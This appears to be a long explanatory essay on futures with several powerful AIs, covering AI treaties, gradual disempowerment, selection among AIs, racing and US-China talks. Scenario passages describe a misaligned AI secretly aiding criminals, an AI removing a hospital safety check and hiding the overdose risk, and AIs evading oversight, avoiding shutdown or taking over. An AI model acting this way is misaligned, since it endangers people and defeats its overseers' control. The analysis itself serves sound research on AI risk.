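Yudkowsky compares hoping that AIs will spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune as that sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to. There are also so many ways to spend $77 that nobody could pay for all of them. In the same way, how big the solar system is won't save humans unless an AI cares about them, and if developers could make an AI care, the solar system's size wouldn't matter.

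Commenters on the post object that Arnault gives a lot to charity and would probably pay $77 to save an alien species from extinction. Humans would also be asking only to keep what they already have. Another commenter replies that earlier generations of AIs could ask for an Earth of their own too, and that humans have let countless harmless species die out. Yudkowsky's comparison counts against the claim that abundance alone would protect humans, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who expects that AIs would care a little about humans and that sparing them would take few resources.

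Soares answers Christiano more directly. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. An AI might well care about something that resembles humans, but it could then replace humans with an improved imitation. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would change it to end the suffering of wild animals. He still doesn't rule out a small future for humans, perhaps inside a computer built from an asteroid.

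A little kindness could also turn out badly for humans. An AI might keep them as pets, or lock them in a world of constant pleasure. It might be willing to give up a small amount of resources to keep each person alive, but less than that would take once it has begun to take Earth apart. Slight preferences could also work against humans. Christiano mentions that an AI might dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

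Nobody has measured how a superintelligence would feel about humans, so the estimates are little more than guesses. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%. Another commenter on Soares's post gave a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would die, and a two-thirds chance that nobody would survive in that case, which implies about a one in three chance of extinction. The commenter later revised both risks downwards.

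The number of AIs matters because a single AI that cared about humans could trade with the others for Earth if they were indifferent to it. If each of three AIs independently has a 20% chance of caring enough, the chance that at least one does is 49%. Real AIs would probably be less independent, since developers train them on similar data with similar methods. A hostile AI could also demand more in return for Earth by threatening the people that another AI wanted to save.

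### Whom an aligned AI would represent

Humans have their best chance if an aligned AI is a party to the deal. It would have its own chips and weapons to bargain with, and it would care about at least some people. Those people would have a claim through it even if they were too weak to threaten anyone and too slow to be useful.

In the 2026 scenario, the only aligned AI, Elara-3, bargains for the United States and its allies, so no party represents the people of China, Russia, India or Brazil. If the reachable universe contains 4 billion galaxies, Elara-3's quarter is a billion. That would be about three galaxies for each of the 340 million people in the United States, or an eighth of a galaxy for each person on Earth. The AIs' bargain sets the size of the human share but leaves the United States to decide which people receive part of it.

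People outside the alliance would have some influence before the deal. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, and governments would have to admit inspectors and hand over chips for the treaty to work. But they would be negotiating over the decoy treaty, without knowing that the AIs were also dividing up space. By the time the governments found out, Consensus-1 would control most of the chips.

After that, they would depend on the kindness of Americans. The argument that sharing would take very little of what the givers have is much stronger for Americans than for AIs. An American share of a billion galaxies, with 100 billion stars each, would contain 10²⁰ stars. Giving one star to every person on Earth would use less than a ten-billionth of that share. Rich countries already give a few tenths of a percent of their income in foreign aid, a fraction millions of times as large. Unless the people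 in charge were far less generous than governments are now, everyone could be very rich.

Wealth wouldn't necessarily give people a say in how they were governed. An AI that obeys a committee will be only as generous to outsiders as the committee tells it to be, and the committee could attach conditions, such as political loyalty. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4's report to the White House gives a few American officials a chance to demand a guaranteed share for every human. Officials in Beijing don't get that chance because they hear only about the decoy.

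## How competition could marginalise humans without any deal

Humans could lose control of the world even if no AI plotted against them and no AIs made a treaty with each other. Companies and governments would hand one task after another to machines that did it better, until people no longer had enough influence to take any of those tasks back. This is called *gradual disempowerment*. Unlike a slow takeover, it doesn't require any AI to want power.

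### The production web

The best-known story of this kind comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021). It begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can also supervise their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and some firms even automate the chief executive's job.

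The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Construction, materials and utility companies link up with factories whose robots can build almost anything, until the group can run without outside input. Critch calls this group the *production web*. One firm in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced their human workers with software and robots and given the workers generous retirement packages.

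People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. This also makes the firms hard to regulate, since antitrust law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. The firms have stopped using ordinary banks, which are too slow, so regulators have no trail of payments to follow. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them happy.

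By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs, so the firms no longer have to please anybody. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humans die out.

Critch then changes who does what in the story, but the ending stays the same. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or decline. Governments could shut the firms down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

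Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, whoever is leading. Similarly, aligning or closing one company would achieve little if a rival took over its customers. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member, so Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align individual AIs.

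His fastest version includes a deal much like the ones in the *AI 2027* scenarios. Three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each in about six hours. To avoid a conflict, the three agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Humans would die even without this deal, because the factories use up what humans need to live.

A reviewer of the post doubts that the real economy is as efficient as the one in these stories. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. These obstacles might only delay the process, but decades of delay would give governments much more time to respond.

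### Why institutions serve people at present

Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper, which covers governments and culture as well as companies. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Employers pay workers because they need the work done. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and a population that doesn't revolt. Culture also depends on people, since a way of life that left its followers unable to feed themselves would die out with them. If AIs can do all the work, institutions will need people less.

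A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, because their earnings fund most of what it does. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, the government would lose little revenue when citizens became poorer. If its police were machines, it also wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

Some governments that live off oil already have little need for their citizens' taxes and give them little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to serve its people, though it is less clear that they could survive if it lost all of them at once.

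Humans losing influence in one area could also speed up its loss in another. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favour automation, while articles and films made by AIs could persuade voters to support those laws. One of Kulveit's co-authors worries less about people failing to get a basic income than about a culture that celebrates handing over power to AIs as quickly as possible.

Workers may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that humans will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AIs working alone. The assistants might lead these teams to produce work that reflects human values less well. If the teams still outcompeted people working without AI, important work would gradually reflect less of what people care about, even while people were still officially doing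 it.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how wages could fall to subsistence if employers can copy workers like any other software. Thomas Malthus argued that higher wages let more children survive, who then competed for work and pushed wages back down. This takes a generation with humans, but copying a digital worker might take minutes.

Suppose a digital accountant costs $2 an hour in chips and electricity, while a human accountant needs at least $10 an hour to live. If the work pays $30, the software's owner makes $28 an hour from each copy and has an incentive to run more. The extra copies push the wage down until it reaches $2, where another copy would make no profit. Human accountants would have had to quit once the wage fell below $10. A shortage of chips could keep the wage higher for a while, but the difference would go to whoever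 owned the chips. People could still earn a living in jobs where customers insist on a human, as long as those customers had an income themselves.

Low wages for AIs could help human owners. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if AIs could keep their earnings, competition between copies might leave them barely able to pay their running costs. Income from property would then be much larger than AIs' income.

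### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks, lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that competition would also change what the AIs are like. Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its features and leaves more copies when those features are useful, even if it has no genes. AIs meet these conditions because companies try many designs, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

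If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has more options. It will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. AIs that deceive their overseers, avoid shutdown or gather power could spread for the same reason. Hendrycks calls these AIs selfish because of how they behave, whether or not they intend to spread.

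Even a small advantage matters if generations are short. Suppose careless AIs start as 1% of the total and leave 1% more copies per generation than careful ones. After n generations, the ratio of careless to careful AIs is

(1/99) × 1.01^n

This passes 1 after 462 generations. At 25 years per generation, that would take humans more than 11,000 years. If companies replaced their AIs every week, it would take about nine years.

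However, selection favours whatever traits the people doing the copying choose to reward. Humans made dogs tamer than wolves by choosing which animals to breed. Governments could similarly select against careless AIs by making them unprofitable. If breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and the fine is $20 million, cheating pays on average only when the chance of detection is below 5%. The argument that competition could marginalise humans seems strongest where no such rules apply, for example between rival armies, or once AIs design their own successors. Hendrycks accepts that enough coordination could stop the process, though he says it would have to be unprecedented.

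### Whether aligned firms would still serve their owners

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano asked why the shareholders would end up with nothing. A firm with aligned AI could automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them, and still use its profits as its owners wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity, and would tell the board what was happening. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned. If so, the production web is a story about failed alignment, which companies tolerate because of competition.

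Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, an AI that runs a company at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but it obeys. Every board would like all companies to keep holding the meetings, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors, and antitrust law may prevent the boards from agreeing on a common rule. Critch therefore considers this a failure to bargain, even though each AI is following its instructions.

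He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because small errors can add up. For example, if each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners valued and nobody corrected the errors, only 37% would be left at the end. Christiano was not convinced, because an AI that does what people want only when they check is what he means by a misaligned AI.

They disagreed, too, about how much of a disadvantage it is to care about people. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while a few reinvest less and spend the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, and the economy grows by a factor of G, then an owner who reinvests a fraction s keeps

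G^(s/0.99 − 1)

of their original share of the economy. For an economy that grows 10,000-fold, this gives:

| Fraction of income reinvested | Part of the original share that remains |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano roughly estimated that an owner who reinvests 95% would lose about half, which is more than the 31% in the table but still a slow loss. He thinks that once the economy had grown so much, human needs would cost so little that owners who paid for them would hardly fall behind. Critch agreed about the long run but worried about the early years, when supporting people would take the largest part of income and the disadvantage would be greatest.

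Carl Shulman, another participant, thought governments would step in. At the time, the United States, its main allies and China accounted for about 40% of the world economy. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than their own survival. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that uncontrolled competition was going to kill them too, and there were few enough major powers that they could realistically reach a bargain.

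Critch wasn't reassured, and imagined a movement within one country that cared more about efficiency than human values and grew too gradually to alarm anyone. By the time the movement gave the country a clear advantage, the country's leaders would be too weak to stop it, and a rival country would have to copy it. In 2021 he put the chance of human extinction this century from such a race at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

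Part of the disagreement is about how hard it will be to check on AIs as they become more capable. If a few people could do it in a couple of days, companies could follow a common rule with little extra work. If each check took as much work as training the AI, many companies would be tempted to skip it. Critch and Christiano agree that a bargain between the companies would help. Critch thinks researchers should work on making such bargains possible, whereas Christiano thinks they would achieve more by working on alignment.

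### Whether everyone would lose control or only most people

Davidson makes a similar objection to Kulveit's paper. If AIs are property, their earnings belong to their owners. If they aren't, governments could tax their wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. And if people still had most of the money, they would decide which films, news and ideas were worth producing.

He expects most people to lose influence, because only a small fraction of them would own much. But he finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could lose control as well. Their AIs could warn them, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing control even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Even if he is right, people who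 owned nothing would still lose their influence.

In reply, Kulveit argues that people can keep formal power but lose real control. Officials still collect British taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI that works for a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution rather than the minister who is supposed to run it. Property also depends on the state to protect it, and someone who has lost their savings can't go back to work if nobody needs workers. Kulveit doesn't think money would give people control of culture either, because culture shapes what they want to buy.

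One weakness of the comparison with kings is that they noticed they were losing power. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after fighting to keep theirs, and later monarchs gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. If today's elites are like those kings, we should expect an open struggle, though the elites wouldn't necessarily win.

Davidson also tries to build the most convincing version of the argument he can. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries, with AIs that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. To get ahead of their neighbours, people let their AIs spend some resources on the AIs' own worthless projects. They come to believe that this is fair to the AIs, and they prefer AIs that play down the long-term risks. People who object tend to start fewer AI companies, so they become a shrinking minority.

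He isn't sure that AIs could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of superintelligent AIs would have years to work on alignment while people were losing influence. Those aligned well enough would probably fix the remaining problems, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work and try to take over. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud is much more pessimistic. He puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, and he thinks people could lose control even if AIs faithfully served their operators.

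The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these accounts leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to the next, but no process that counteracts this. Jedlička finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He predicts that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

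Billions of people would probably fight to keep their influence, but they would become less able to do so as employers and governments needed them less. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a tax revolt works because the government needs the money. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the danger is least obvious. It could also end in a conflict that left everyone worse off.

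### What the labour market shows so far

Economists can already measure some of the first steps. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but that the share of companies seeing any effect on their operating profit has stayed at 37%.

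These figures fit the early stage of Critch's scenario, but they fit a much better outcome equally well. Earlier machines also replaced some workers, who mostly found other jobs, and their governments still needed them. Young people may be moving into less exposed work, or companies may be hiring fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. A firm counts as a user of AI whether it uses a chatbot to write emails or has handed over its decisions.

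Reassuring employment figures wouldn't rule out a sudden replacement of human workers. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms can employ humans, machines or both. If firms do best with a mixture, they gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. But if each firm uses only humans or only machines, human firms can disappear all at once when machine production becomes cheaper. Suppose human firms can make a product for $100. Nobody loses a job while the cost for machine firms falls from $150 to $101, but when it falls another $2, the human firms can no longer compete.

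Employment figures could also stay high while people lost control of the work itself. A lawyer who approves whatever an AI drafts still counts as employed. The share of taxes that comes from wages, or the amount of trade that takes place without a person approving the deal on either side, would be more informative. If wages began to provide much less of governments' income, that would show that governments needed workers less, but it would take longer to find out whether governments had begun to treat workers worse.

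## How worlds with one powerful AI compare with worlds with many

In a world with many powerful AIs, humans could lose out if the AIs make a treaty that ignores human interests, if they go to war, or if competition gradually makes humans unnecessary. A single AI would have no rivals to bargain with or fight, but humans would then depend entirely on that AI and on whoever controls it. A small calculation shows which assumptions someone needs to make to prefer one world over the other.

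### One AI or three

Suppose each AI has a 0.3 probability of being aligned, however the others turn out. A single AI would control everything, so humans would have a 30% chance of getting everything and a 70% chance of getting nothing. Now suppose there are three AIs with a third of all resources each. The probability that exactly k of them are aligned is

C(3, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(3 − k)

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to pick k AIs out of three. This gives 34.3% for none, 44.1% for one, 18.9% for two and 2.7% for all three. On average, humans still get 30% of everything. But their chance of getting at least a third rises to 65.7%, while their chance of getting everything falls to 2.7%.

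Which world is better depends on what humans need. The table shows the chance of a good outcome, except in the two rows where value depends on the size of the human share. Those rows show the average value as a percentage of the best possible.

| Assumption | One AI | Three AIs | Five AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI is enough, even with a small share | 30% | 65.7% | 83.2% |
| Value is the square root of the human share | 30% | 44% | 49% |
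| Value is proportional to the human share | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Aligned AIs must outnumber misaligned ones | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| One misaligned AI ruins everything | 30% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

People who mainly want to be safe and comfortable should prefer three AIs to one if the aligned ones can protect what they have. If two galaxies are always twice as good as one, the number of AIs makes no difference. If any misaligned AI could release a plague that nobody can stop, a single AI is far better, because only one AI has to turn out well.

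Nobody knows which row is right. Suppose a third of space is enough for humans, but there is a probability d that one misaligned AI can ruin everything. Three AIs then give a good outcome with probability

0.657 × (1 − d) + 0.027 × d

This exceeds 0.3 when d is below about 57%. For someone who values space in proportion to its quantity, three AIs have no advantage over one to begin with, so any d above zero makes three worse than one.

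### Whether aligned AIs could hold their own

Which row applies depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, one aligned AI can protect its third of the world against two misaligned ones. If neither is easier, the aligned AIs may need a majority. Criminals don't take over human societies because everyone else outnumbers them, and aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones in the same way. But this only favours having many AIs if most of them are aligned. If each AI independently has a 70% chance of being aligned, most of a group of three will be aligned 78.4% of the time. If the chance is 30%, an aligned majority is less likely than a single aligned AI.

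According to the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, aligned and misaligned AIs would each have two advantages. An aligned AI can truthfully say that it is aligned, and a false story is harder to keep consistent. It can also win human support. In the scenario, the US government makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris Labs, where more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3, the aligned AI. This lets it catch up with Agent-4 and Deep-2.

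A misaligned AI gains more from attacking than an aligned one does. Developers train AIs to be harmless, so an aligned AI may hold back, while a misaligned one can use whichever kind of attack is hardest to stop, such as biological weapons or hacking. The misaligned AI also doesn't need anyone's permission. Agent-4, which is misaligned, secretly helps hackers and criminal gangs, and governments then use it to fight the crime wave. Elara-3, which is aligned, would not consider such a plan, or would at least ask its developers first.

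The misaligned AIs' advantages take effect sooner. An AI can launch a cyberattack immediately, whereas people need time to find out which AI is telling the truth and give it more chips. The scenario's author thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had been slower to overtake them. If he is right, an equal split of power, as in the simple model, would be dangerous for the aligned side unless defence is clearly easier than attack.

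Defences such as secure data centres and protection against engineered diseases make it harder for a misaligned AI to take over, but they also make it harder for an aligned AI to remove misaligned rivals. Many safety measures therefore make a world with several AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

### Flaws that AIs share

The model assumes that whether one of the three AIs is aligned is independent of whether the others are, but developers use similar data and methods. If one company's training fails to produce the intended goals, its competitors' training may well fail too. Two misaligned AIs might have different goals, but this doesn't help humans if neither set of goals includes human welfare.

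Suppose that with probability c all three AIs share the same fate, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned is then

0.3 × c + 0.657 × (1 − c)

Suppose each of three AIs has a 30% chance of being aligned, and c is the chance that a common cause makes them all aligned or all misaligned. Otherwise, their outcomes are independent. If c is 0.5, the chance that at least one is aligned is 48%. If c is 1, it is 30%, the same as with one AI. But if one misaligned AI can ruin everything, all three must be aligned, and a common cause makes that more likely. The chance that all three are aligned rises from 2.7% when c is 0 to 16% when c is 0.5.

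Some evidence suggests that current models tend to make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted between models from different companies. These shared mistakes cast doubt on the assumption that different AIs would fail independently, though mistakes on a test don't prove that the models' goals share flaws.

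Shared flaws also weaken plans in which AIs check each other. If three independent checkers each miss a hidden problem 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. If they have identical blind spots, all three will miss it once in ten. People watching the checkers might not notice a shared mistake, because the checkers also agree when they are all right.

More companies could produce a wider variety of AIs if they try different methods. In the 2026 scenario, two companies give their AIs an internal form of reasoning that humans can't read, while Elaris Labs keeps using readable text until it finds a safer way to switch. The AI Futures Project expects that a wider variety would make both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely to appear. The first and last rows of the table show the same trade-off.

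### What racing does to safety

Rival developers have less time for safety work, so racing could bring the 0.3 down. If each of three AIs is aligned with probability q, and a third of space is enough, they match a single AI with a 0.3 chance when

1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.3

This gives q ≈ 0.11. Racing could therefore cut each AI's chance by almost two thirds before three AIs became worse than one. If the AIs shared the same fate half the time, q would have to stay above about 0.17 for three to remain better. Someone who values space in proportion to its quantity would lose from any reduction in q.

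The 2026 scenario illustrates how competition could affect safety. OpenBrain uses only 3% of its computing power for safety, and Elaris Labs uses 7%. NeuroMorph, the third company, uses 4% until a flaw in its AI's work kills four patients. The AI was updating software that dispenses medicine in a hospital, and it removed a safety check to make the software faster. It knew this could cause overdoses and didn't tell anyone. NeuroMorph then raises the share it uses for safety to 9%, and after the American companies merge, they use 20% of their computing power for alignment and control.

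These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real argument for competition. Companies that need customers release their AIs early, so the public sees dangerous behaviour while the AIs are still fairly weak. A company without rivals could keep its AI secret until it was much more powerful. The scenario's author thinks racing raises the risk of catastrophe but early releases lower it, because governments and companies respond to the dangerous behaviour they see.

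Developers can also learn from earlier failures if the first powerful AI doesn't take over. Researchers in 2015 would have struggled to align a model like GPT-4 without having seen one, but later researchers found, by trial and error, methods that work fairly well. Suppose three AIs arrive one after another, with chances of being aligned of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance that at least one is aligned is 79%. If they all get equal shares, humans can expect 40% of everything, compared with 30% if the first AI takes it all, so even someone who values space in proportion to its amount would prefer three AIs to one. But the first AI might not leave equal shares for the others.

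A race could also end with only one AI, and its safety work would have been just as rushed. If racing lowers each AI's chance to 0.2, a single winner gives humans a 20% chance, while three independent survivors give them a 49% chance of at least a third of the universe. The usual 30% for a single AI assumes that someone built it without a race, so that figure doesn't apply to an AI that is alone because it won one.

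### War and abuse of power

Three AIs might go to war. If the war would destroy everything and had probability w, the 65.7% would fall to 65.7% × (1 − w). Three AIs would still be better than one if w was below about 54%, again assuming that a third of space is enough. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could make miscalculation more likely, since a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons.

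Several small problems can add up. Suppose racing lowers each AI's chance to 0.2, the three AIs share the same fate half of the time, and war destroys everything in 10% of cases. The chance that humans get at least a third of space is then 31%, almost the same as with one AI built without a race. But the average human share is 18%, compared with 30% with the single AI.

The figure for the single AI is also too optimistic, because it counts an AI as a success if it obeys its owners, whatever they want. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government racing to superintelligence would face three dangers in turn. Rivals might start a war to stop it, the government might lose control of the AI, and the few people in charge of the AI might use it against their own country. If the chance of avoiding each danger were 70%, the chance of avoiding all three would be 34%.

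Secrecy makes the last danger worse. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives the example of the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of members of Congress knew it existed, and Vice President Truman found out only after Roosevelt died. The project still needed many thousands of workers, whereas the owners of an AI that could replace soldiers, police and intelligence analysts would depend on fewer people who could refuse an order.

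If the people who control an aligned AI abuse their power half the time, humans in the model have a 15% chance of a good outcome with a single AI. With three independent AIs and separate owners, there is a 39% chance that at least one AI is aligned and has a decent owner. Separate owners might also behave better because they have rivals to fear, and people could perhaps escape from one to another. But one decent owner can help only if the others can't conquer that owner's share or close their borders.

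### One AI under many governments

The number of powerful AIs can differ from the number of people or governments that control them. Bostrom's idea of a singleton covers both a dictatorship and a binding agreement among many parties. Several proposals are meant to use this difference to avoid a race without giving anyone complete power.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of democracies build AI together and ban anyone else in their countries from doing the most advanced training runs. Even a short monopoly could let them pause for a few months at a time, which could be very valuable if AI were improving quickly. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making chips.

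The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. But choosing the AI's goals or releasing its weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder could switch all of them off. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights. These measures are meant to stop the American government from taking the finished AI.

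Forethought's author tentatively prefers this plan to the alternatives he considers realistic, but he worries about slow decisions and too much power in one project. He also dislikes that it leaves out most of the world. Countries that agreed not to build their own advanced AIs would get a share of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that didn't trust the promise would still have a reason to race, and China, which the plan encourages to join later, might be one of them.

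Bostrom proposes keeping AI in companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. A project owned by the American state would exclude about 96% of humanity from control. Worldwide share ownership is also very unequal, but Bostrom estimates that it is slightly more equal than a split in which every American gets the same stake and everyone else gets nothing. Foreign governments might also be less hostile to a company they partly owned.

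He takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. With several, a company that refused to sell a harmful product might just lose the business to a competitor, which he considers a reason to have very few. His plan also depends on governments respecting property rights when a company on their territory is about to become more powerful than they are. He suggests placing data centres in several countries to make the company harder to seize.

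### Whether states could agree to wait

Another option is for nobody to build superintelligence yet. Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might race even if it feared the result. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they should build it. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, they should wait.

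Katzke and Futerman call this a *trust dilemma*. Each side would rather hold back if the other does too, but would race if it expected the other to race. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, this can be solved without a penalty for racing if each side has enough evidence that the other is holding back.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each situation arises. Two states can either pause or race, and a race carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control of its AI. Let W be how much a safe winner gains over a safe loser, from 0 to 1, and let C be the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A third quantity, σ, measures how uncertain it is who will win. If the states are equally capable, each prefers to pause when the other pauses if

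C > (W / 0.30) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and prefers to pause even when the other races if

C > (0.85W / 0.30) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. Their formulas give these results:

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
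| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If leaders think losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good, they race in the first situation but could agree to pause in the other two. A pause is harder to agree on if leaders believe the race will leave only one power, because coming second would then mean losing everything. If several powers would survive, each has less to lose by waiting. But Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more states in the race, so having many rivals makes a pause easier in one way and harder in another.

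The model treats the race as a single decision and each state as a single decision-maker, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, and cite public polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that a government would give up a lead out of worry.

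### Many developers under one treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a way to keep many AI developers while stopping them from racing. In its story, America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The aim, as quoted in Axios' *First look*, is a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to Astral Codex Ten, describes a plan in which two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and trace 98.5% of the existing ones. All of these chips go to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can visit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to compete, but under a limit on how capable their AIs may be, which both countries raise at the same time.

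In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They use these AIs to work on alignment, but keep them in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out an AI's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Only around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, do they give the AIs control of things like nuclear weapons, so that no president or general can use these weapons to seize power.

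The plan also limits economic growth. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, which could start another arms race. The countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that all of them can monitor.

Waiting too long is also dangerous. Treaties often collapse, and cheaper chips and better methods make secret projects easier every year. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. This assumes that investigators could trace the other 98.5%.

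A reader of *AI 2040* doubts that private companies would survive such a deal. If a government believed that superintelligence was dangerous enough to require a treaty with China, it would probably want to take over the companies. The plan could then turn into two national projects, which would concentrate power further. AIs that learned from each other may also share flaws that make them poor guards for each other.

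*AI 2040* also ends with AIs bargaining, because each country or company can give its aligned AIs its own values and leave them to settle the conflicts. Unlike the treaties in the other scenarios, this bargain happens after the AIs have been aligned, so each party represents people. People with less power would still depend on the generosity of those with more.

### Where talks between America and China stand

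The real negotiations are much more modest. America and China agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks could give Washington a better idea of China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, July 2026).

China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Such a channel could help if one country's AI broke into the other's computers and the first country's government had to prove that it hadn't ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would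 count as an incident and who would answer the call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said that America would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two countries had scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27.

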